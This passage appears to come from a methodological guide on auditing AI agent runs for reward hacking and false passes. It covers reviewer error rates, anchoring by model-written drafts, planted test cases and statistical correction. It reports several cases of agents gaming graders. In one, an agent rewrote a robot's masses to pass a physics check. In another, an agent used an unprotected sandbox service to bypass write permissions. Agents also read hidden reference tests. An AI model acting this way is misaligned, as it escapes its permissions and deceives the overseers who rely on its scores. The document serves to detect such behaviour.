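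When failures are rare, wrongly rejecting good runs does more damage than missing bad ones, because there are many more good runs to reject. A 2% error rate would be excellent for most kinds of annotation, but here it almost doubles the number of runs labelled as false passes. A larger sample or a better selection rule doesn't correct this, because the standard errors in the earlier sections measure only random variation from sampling.

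### What the record leaves out

Even with unlimited time, a reviewer may not be able to reach the right verdict from the trajectory alone. In *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), three annotators looked for reward hacking in 456 agent runs, and two cases show what a transcript can leave out.

One agent had to write a program that makes a simulated two-legged robot walk, jump and run. Its program contained a function that rewrote the robot's description so that its parts weighed almost nothing, and almost any movement would then pass the physics check. In the recorded commands, the agent edited only its own files. The tampering happened when the grader ran the submitted program, after the agent had finished. A reviewer could have caught it only by reading the submitted code, where a comment describes what the function does.

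In the other case, the agent had no permission to write to the folder where the grader looked for its answer. It found an unprotected service that controlled the sandbox, the sealed-off computer it was running on, and used that service to put its file in the folder. It then read the file back, so the transcript appears to show a successful hack. But the grader's validity check rejected the file and the run received a reward of zero, so this was an attempt at reward hacking but not a false pass.

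The annotators used several kinds of evidence besides the transcript to settle their labels:

- The grader's source code showed which tricks could have affected the score.
- The outcome record showed whether an attempt had reached the reward.
- The environment's build files and the task's configuration showed whether the agent had had the opportunity in the first place.

Some attempts relied on a weakness that the grader did not have. Zheng and colleagues say that annotators could settle those cases only because the reward records and the grader's output were still available.

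They also tested how well Claude Opus 5 could detect reward hacking without this evidence. The model received the task description, transcript and final result for runs from 26 tasks, and judged each run three times. By majority vote, it missed 65% of the runs with reward hacking and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. Its single-trial accuracy was 36%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

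The result doesn't quite support Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that a transcript alone contains too little information for reliable detection. If the transcripts contained no useful information, the model should have been right about half the time. It was wrong much more than half the time, which suggests that it consistently misread the signs or applied a different definition of reward hacking. The definition is a likely problem, since Zheng and colleagues found that benchmarks differ on whether to count a failed attempt or an exploit that the agent abandoned. They also did not test people with the transcript alone, so the 65% and 62.5% figures are not estimates of human error.

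Some agents work more through the command line than the screen, so a reviewer who sees only screenshots will miss much of what they did. Hu and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 had an official score of 45.1% on MyPCBench, a benchmark of desktop tasks. When their judge read terminal output, tool responses and action logs as well as screenshots, GPT-5.5 scored 85.0%. However, they counted a task as solved if any of three runs succeeded, and the official score uses a different measure, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from the additional evidence.

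A developer may also hide the model's reasoning. Liang and colleagues used only models with visible reasoning because they considered it necessary for detailed auditing. Without it, a reviewer can see that an agent opened the right page and gave the wrong answer, but may not be able to tell whether the agent misread the page or ignored it.

### Rare failures and long sessions

In a random sample from the worked pool, about one run in 33 would be a false pass. Psychology experiments suggest that people can miss a larger share of false passes when they are this rare.

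Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for a target object in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when a hundredth did.

Trained professionals show this effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

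If trajectory reviewers miss a larger share of failures when failures are rarer, comparisons between selection rules become distorted. Suppose they miss 30% of false passes in a random sample, where 3% of runs are false passes, but only 16% among the highest-reward runs, where 12% are. The measured rates would be 2.1% and 10.1%, so the high-reward runs would seem to have almost five times the false-pass rate of the pool, when the true ratio is four. Mixing both samples into one queue should reduce the difference in miss rates, because reviewers' expectations would then depend on how common failures are in the whole queue.

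These numbers probably don't apply to trajectory review. People searching a picture decide in seconds, and some misses happen because the "nothing here" response becomes a habit. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found far fewer misses when people could take back their last answer. Reviewers who spend 30 minutes on a run and write down their reasons are less likely to make that mistake. However, people who seldom find a target also tend to stop searching sooner and demand stronger evidence before they report one. Both seem plausible in a reviewer who has just read thirty uneventful trajectories.

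Attention also declines over time. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Their detection rate fell by about 10% to 15% within the first half hour, then declined more slowly.

This result is harder to apply to trajectories. Mackworth's observers did a monotonous task at a pace they couldn't control, and couldn't go back to check a jump they had missed. A reviewer can pause, scroll back and search the text. But half an hour is about the length of a single coding review, and reading an average search run in full would take longer than Mackworth's whole session.

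## Running the review so that its labels can be trusted

An auditor can prevent some reviewer errors by organising the review well, and can measure others and correct for them. The review has five steps:

1. Write the question as a verdict with cited evidence. The form should ask whether the reviewer accepts the run as having done the task, list the requirements, and ask for the number of the step that settles each one. Accepting a run should take as much evidence as rejecting it, because reviewers miss a false pass by accepting it. The instructions should also settle borderline cases beforehand. In *OSReward*, for example, a correct answer counts as a failure if the agent didn't obtain or verify it through its environment. A reviewer who can't decide marks "can't tell" and gives the reason, and the run stays in the sample.

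2. Train the reviewers on shared cases. Pisupati and colleagues had their annotators study the guidelines, label practice runs and discuss the results as a group. The auditor should choose practice runs that include false passes, because 15 random runs from the worked pool would contain none 63% of the time. Practice also exposes bad definitions. Liang and colleagues found in a pilot that some of their failure categories overlapped. They merged categories and then went back to the runs, rather than converting the old labels automatically.

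3. Shuffle the selected and random runs into one list, so that reviewers don't know why anyone picked a run. The form should hide the reward, the judges' verdicts and the region, and someone who isn't reviewing should keep the selection log. With quotas of 60/60/80, reviewers who knew which 80 runs had raised no suspicion might skim them, and each false pass among those stands for 100 runs. Blinding is never perfect, since a three-line solution to a very hard task looks suspicious in any list.

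4. Review independently. Reviewers don't see each other's verdicts, and they write down their reasons before they submit. The annotators for *OSReward* replayed each run step by step and had to explain every verdict, which discourages snap judgements and gives senior reviewers something to examine when people disagree.

5. Adjudicate the splits. In *OSReward*, two senior reviewers looked at each contested run together and agreed on a verdict instead of counting votes. The auditor should keep the original labels as well, because agreement between reviewers only means something if it comes from verdicts they reached separately.

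### Several labels on a few runs, or one on many

In *OSReward*, six graduate students gave three independent verdicts on each of 1,128 runs. All three verdicts agreed on 75% of the runs, and senior reviewers adjudicated the other 282. In a later check of 373 runs, many of them contested, senior reviewers found 18 with wrong labels. The benchmark's 800 hours covered the labelling, the adjudication and this later check.

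That expense is easier to justify for a benchmark than for an audit. Researchers used the *OSReward* labels to test 27 judges, and one wrong label affects every judge's score. An auditor estimating a failure rate can tolerate some wrong labels if their effect on the average is small or can be corrected.

Pisupati and colleagues used fewer labels. Their three annotators all labelled the same first 15 runs, then divided up the rest so that each remaining run got one label. A senior annotator periodically checked the decisions. Fifteen runs give only a rough measure of agreement. If two reviewers gave the same verdict on 12 of 15 runs, the 95% interval for their agreement would be 52% to 96%. An initial batch also can't show whether reviewers disagree more later, so it's better to spread some shared runs through the whole queue.

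Suppose each reviewer catches 70% of false passes and wrongly flags 2% of sound runs. In a full review of the worked pool, about half the flags (194 of 404) would be wrong, as in the earlier example with similar error rates. The reported rate of false passes would be 4.0% when the true rate is 3%.

The table compares three ways of using 200 readings. The second row assumes that the three reviewers' errors are independent. The third row assumes that a second reader, who checks the evidence cited for each flag, upholds 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the wrong ones.

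| Use of 200 readings | Runs covered | False passes caught | Sound runs wrongly flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label per run | 200 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.0% |
| Three labels per run, majority decides | 66 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 2.5% |
| One label per run, second reading of every flag | 192 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 2.1% |

Having three reviewers label each run and taking the majority vote removes nearly all the wrong flags, but the reviewers cover only a third as many runs. Having a second reading of only the flagged runs removes most of the wrong flags and takes about eight extra readings. It doesn't catch runs that the first reader wrongly passed, so the reported rate is too low. A majority vote also helps little with those runs if reviewers tend to overlook the same things.

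### Drafts written by a model

A long run can take hours to read, so auditors are often tempted to let a model read it first. Liang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to pre-screen failed search runs. The model received the question, the agent's answer, the correct answer and the full trajectory, and proposed a few places where the error might be, with a reason for each. One annotator then checked the proposals and could move or discard them.

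They chose a pre-screening model that was not among the three they were evaluating, so no evaluated model helped produce the labels it was scored against. The separation is incomplete because one of the three, Claude Opus 4.8, is a later model from the same developer as the pre-screening model, and the two may make similar mistakes. In an audit of false passes, the pre-screening model should likewise not be the judge under audit, and preferably not a related model. Most runs in such an audit are sound, so a model that has to propose errors may also propose some that don't exist.

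*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, July 2026), a study of coding agents, gave the model a larger role. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted all the labels for 1,794 runs, totalling more than 63,000 steps, and cited evidence for them. Two people then independently read the full trajectory of each failed run, checked the evidence and finalised every label. Their agreement was high, with a kappa between 0.78 and 0.94 depending on the label, but both had started from the same draft.

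In Annotrace, the workbench by Huang and colleagues, a model drafts answers to the same questions about each step that the human reviewer will answer. The software records whether a person or the model gave each answer, and it never overwrites a human decision with a suggestion. Huang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.82, but this measures agreement between two models on 22 answers from six runs, so it isn't evidence about people.

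| Aid | What the model supplies | What people do | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-screening (Liang and colleagues) | Possible error locations, with reasons | One person checks, corrects or discards them | None, because each run has one annotator |
| Full draft (Zhao and colleagues) | Every label, with evidence | Two people read the run and finalise the labels | Kappa 0.78 to 0.94 between people with the same draft |
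| Step-level tool (Huang and colleagues) | An answer to each question about a step | The reviewer accepts or changes it | Kappa 0.82 between two models |

### How a draft anchors reviewers

People who see a suggested answer tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. If two reviewers see the same suggestion, they will agree more often even if neither becomes more accurate. Suppose two reviewers pick the same decisive step in 40% of runs, as they did in the mixed runs that Zhang and colleagues studied, and each would also pick the draft's step 40% of the time without seeing it. Now show both the draft, and let each simply accept its step in 60% of runs. Their agreement becomes

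0.6 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.62.

The first term covers runs where both auditors accept the draft, the second covers runs where only one does, and the third covers runs where neither does. Agreement rises from 40% to 62% even though neither auditor has read the trajectory more carefully.

In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators assigned topics to transcripts with and without a model's suggestions. Their agreement with the model, measured by kappa, averaged 43.9% without the suggestions and 71.5% with them.

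*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled themes in excerpts from community conversations. Some workers saw labels suggested by a language model, and a control group saw none. Workers with suggestions reported more confidence but weren't faster. On the main set, they took 66 to 91 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 for the control group. Part of the extra time probably went on answering a question about the quality of the suggestions.

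The suggestions also changed the labels, and the model scored significantly better against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The same effect in an audit would make the judge look more accurate than it is and hide some of its false passes. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether recommended products exist in a shop's catalogue, acknowledges that its own human check has this problem, because the labelling form showed the judge's verdict.

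Both experiments used text that reasonable people judge differently. Anchoring may be weaker when a reviewer can check a fact, such as whether the agent ran a command. But when a draft overlooks an error, the reviewer has no claim to check, and that is the more dangerous mistake in an audit of false passes.

To test for anchoring, an auditor can pick a random 40 of the 200 runs and hide the model's drafts for them from the reviewers. The auditor then compares how often reviewers agree with the draft on those 40 runs and on the other 160. If they agree on 60% of the 40 and 80% of the 160, the difference is 20 points with a standard error of about 8, which is good evidence of anchoring.

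The comparison should use detailed answers, such as which requirement the agent broke or at which step it did so. Comparing overall verdicts would reveal little, because nearly every run is acceptable and the 40 unaided runs would contain only about one false pass.

A more cautious procedure has the reviewer record a verdict before opening the draft. The log then holds an unaided label for every run, along with any changes the reviewer made after reading the draft. This saves no reading time, but the reviewer can still use the draft to correct an error they missed.

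### Planted cases with known answers

An auditor can measure reviewers' errors by mixing in runs whose correct verdict is already known. The auditor can then count how many of the known false passes a reviewer catches and how many of the known sound runs the reviewer wrongly flags. The planted runs should look like the rest of the queue and go through the same steps, including the second reading of flags.

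Confirmed false passes from earlier audits are one source. Another is TRACE, a collection by Deshpande and colleagues of 268 trajectories with reward hacking and 249 without. Three software engineers reviewed the generated runs, accepted about 81% of them and agreed with a kappa of 0.82. They rejected a higher share of runs in the subjective categories of hack, so the collection may contain fewer ambiguous cases than a real pool.

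Environments with built-in hacks provide labels that don't depend on a reader's opinion. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) put language models in text games with a simulated file system that contained planted shortcuts, such as a hidden file with the solution. A program recorded when an agent used one.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, did the same for 89 realistic coding tasks. They put the reference solution and the tests in a folder named "admin" and installed software that logs every access to the planted files. They released 2,225 agent runs.

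An auditor has to choose among these runs with care, for several reasons:

- An agent may open the planted files and still fail the task, in which case the run isn't a false pass.
- Opening the files may not make a run unacceptable. In one run without any warning in its instructions, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. Runs whose instructions explicitly forbade reading the tests are clearer cases.
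- A run without a logged access isn't necessarily sound, because the agent may have exploited some other weakness. Roth and colleagues describe their measured rates as lower bounds for this reason. The runs can therefore help to measure how many false passes reviewers catch, but not how many sound runs they wrongly flag.
- Reviewers will soon learn to search for "admin", so a few such runs are enough.

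### Paying for effort on planted cases

Planted cases can also give reviewers a reason to read carefully. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, analyse reviewers who see an AI's answer and can either check it or just submit it. If pay depends only on accuracy, careful checking earns more only when the AI is wrong. If the AI is wrong 3% of the time and each corrected error earns a $10 bonus, reading carefully adds at most 30 cents per run on average. Yin and colleagues prove that, under every pay rule based only on accuracy, the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as the AI improves.

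They propose making the AI's answer wrong on purpose in a random share of tasks and paying reviewers a bonus for correcting it. If the share is 10% and the bonus is again $10, careful reading raises a reviewer's expected pay by up to a dollar per run, however good the AI is. The wrong answers can be deliberate alterations or real mistakes that people corrected earlier. Reviewers are less likely to recognise that real mistakes were planted, but the auditor needs a supply of them.

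If an auditor paid only for catching planted false passes, a reviewer could earn every bonus by rejecting every run. The auditor should therefore also pay for correctly passing planted sound runs. The theory assumes rational reviewers who know the AI's error rate and the share of planted tasks. Yin and colleagues tested their method on survey and protein data with simulated reviewers, so its benefit for real trajectory reviews is unknown.

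### Correcting the reported rate

Planted cases provide the two numbers that the auditor needs to correct the reported rate. These are the catch rate, which is the share of false passes that reviewers flag, and the wrong-flag rate, which is the share of sound runs that they flag. Every flag is either a caught false pass or a wrongly flagged sound run, so on average

reported rate = true rate × catch rate + (1 − true rate) × wrong-flag rate.

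For the reviewer in the example, this is 0.03 × 0.70 + 0.97 × 0.02 = 0.0404. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

reported rate − wrong-flag rate = true rate × (catch rate − wrong-flag rate),

and dividing gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which two researchers published in 1978:

true rate = (reported rate − wrong-flag rate) / (catch rate − wrong-flag rate) = (0.0404 − 0.02) / (0.70 − 0.02) = 0.03.

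Lee and colleagues use the same formula, in different notation, to correct a judge's pass rate. Dividing the flag rate by the catch rate alone would give 0.0404 / 0.70 = 5.8%, almost twice the true rate, because it treats every flag as correct.

The correction recovers the 3% exactly only if the auditor knows both error rates exactly. With rates estimated from planted cases, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

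[R(1 − R) / n + (1 − T)² × W(1 − W) / s + T² × C(1 − C) / f] / (C − W)²,

where R is the reported rate, T the true rate, W the wrong-flag rate and C the catch rate. The audit has n ordinary reviews, s planted sound runs and f planted false passes.

If reviewers are perfect, the rate estimated from a random sample of 200 runs has a standard error of 1.2 points. With the imperfect reviewers in the example, the corrected rate has a standard error of 2.0 points even if the auditor knows their error rates exactly. If the auditor estimates those error rates from 50 planted false passes and 50 planted sound runs, the standard error rises to 3.5 points, which is larger than the rate itself.

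Suppose reviewers in such an audit flag 8 of 200 ordinary runs, 35 of the 50 planted false passes and 1 of the 50 sound runs. The interval Lee and colleagues recommend for the share of false passes is then 0 to about 10%. The Clopper–Pearson interval for 8 flags in 200 is narrower, 1.7% to 7.7%, but it estimates how often reviewers flag runs, not how many runs are false passes.

Nearly all the extra uncertainty comes from the wrong-flag rate. Keep the reported rate at 4.04% and the catch rate at 70%, and vary only how many of the 50 planted sound runs reviewers flag:

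| Sound runs flagged, out of 50 | Estimated wrong-flag rate | Corrected false-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.8% |
| 1 | 2% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 6% | −3.1% |

If reviewers wrongly flag 2% of sound runs, they will flag none of the 50 planted sound runs in 36% of audits, one in 37%, two in 19% and three or more in 8%. The auditor should therefore plant more sound runs than false passes. Lee and colleagues suggest a small pilot to decide the split. In this example, planting 80 sound runs and 20 false passes instead of 50 of each would reduce the standard error from 3.5 points to 3.1.

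Having a second reader check every flag helps much more. At the error rates assumed for the second reader, the two readings together catch 63% of false passes and wrongly flag 0.2% of sound runs. For 192 ordinary runs, the corrected rate has a standard error of 1.6 points if the auditor knows these rates, and 1.9 points if the auditor estimates them from 50 planted runs of each kind. Even if the second reader made independent errors at the same rates as the first, the standard error with known rates would be 1.8 points, still lower than with single labels.

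With so few flags, it is sensible to check the formula by simulation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimates how often pairs of peer-review comments are similar, using a model whose two error rates were measured on 164 pairs with known answers. It redraws the sample and both error rates 10,000 times, applies the correction each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results. An auditor can do the same with the counts from ordinary and planted runs.

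The correction fails when the judge finds too few defects or there are too few labelled examples. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge found no defects in one batch of conversations from a production agent, although human review had confirmed 23, so the formula gives zero or less. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one catalogue had only 3 labelled examples of one class, and three of its four corrected rates fell below zero. An auditor who gets a negative rate should report it as a sign that the error rates are too uncertain, not as evidence that the pool has no false passes.

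Planting more cases doesn't help if reviewers' error rates on them differ from those on the rest of the pool. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes the same point about calibration cases for an automatic scorer. If the planted false passes are so obvious that reviewers catch 90% of them, but only 70% of the real ones, the corrected rate in the example becomes 0.0204 / 0.88 = 2.3% instead of 3%. If instead the planted sound runs are unusually clean and reviewers wrongly flag only 1% of them, the corrected rate is 0.0304 / 0.69 = 4.4%.

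When runs are selected at unequal rates, applying the correction to a weighted rate also requires that reviewers make errors at the same rates in every region of the pool. Shuffling makes that more plausible, because it removes one reason to read some runs more carefully than others. But a subtle exploit among the highest-reward runs is still harder to recognise than an ordinary mistake elsewhere, and few audits will have enough planted cases to measure the error rates separately for each region.
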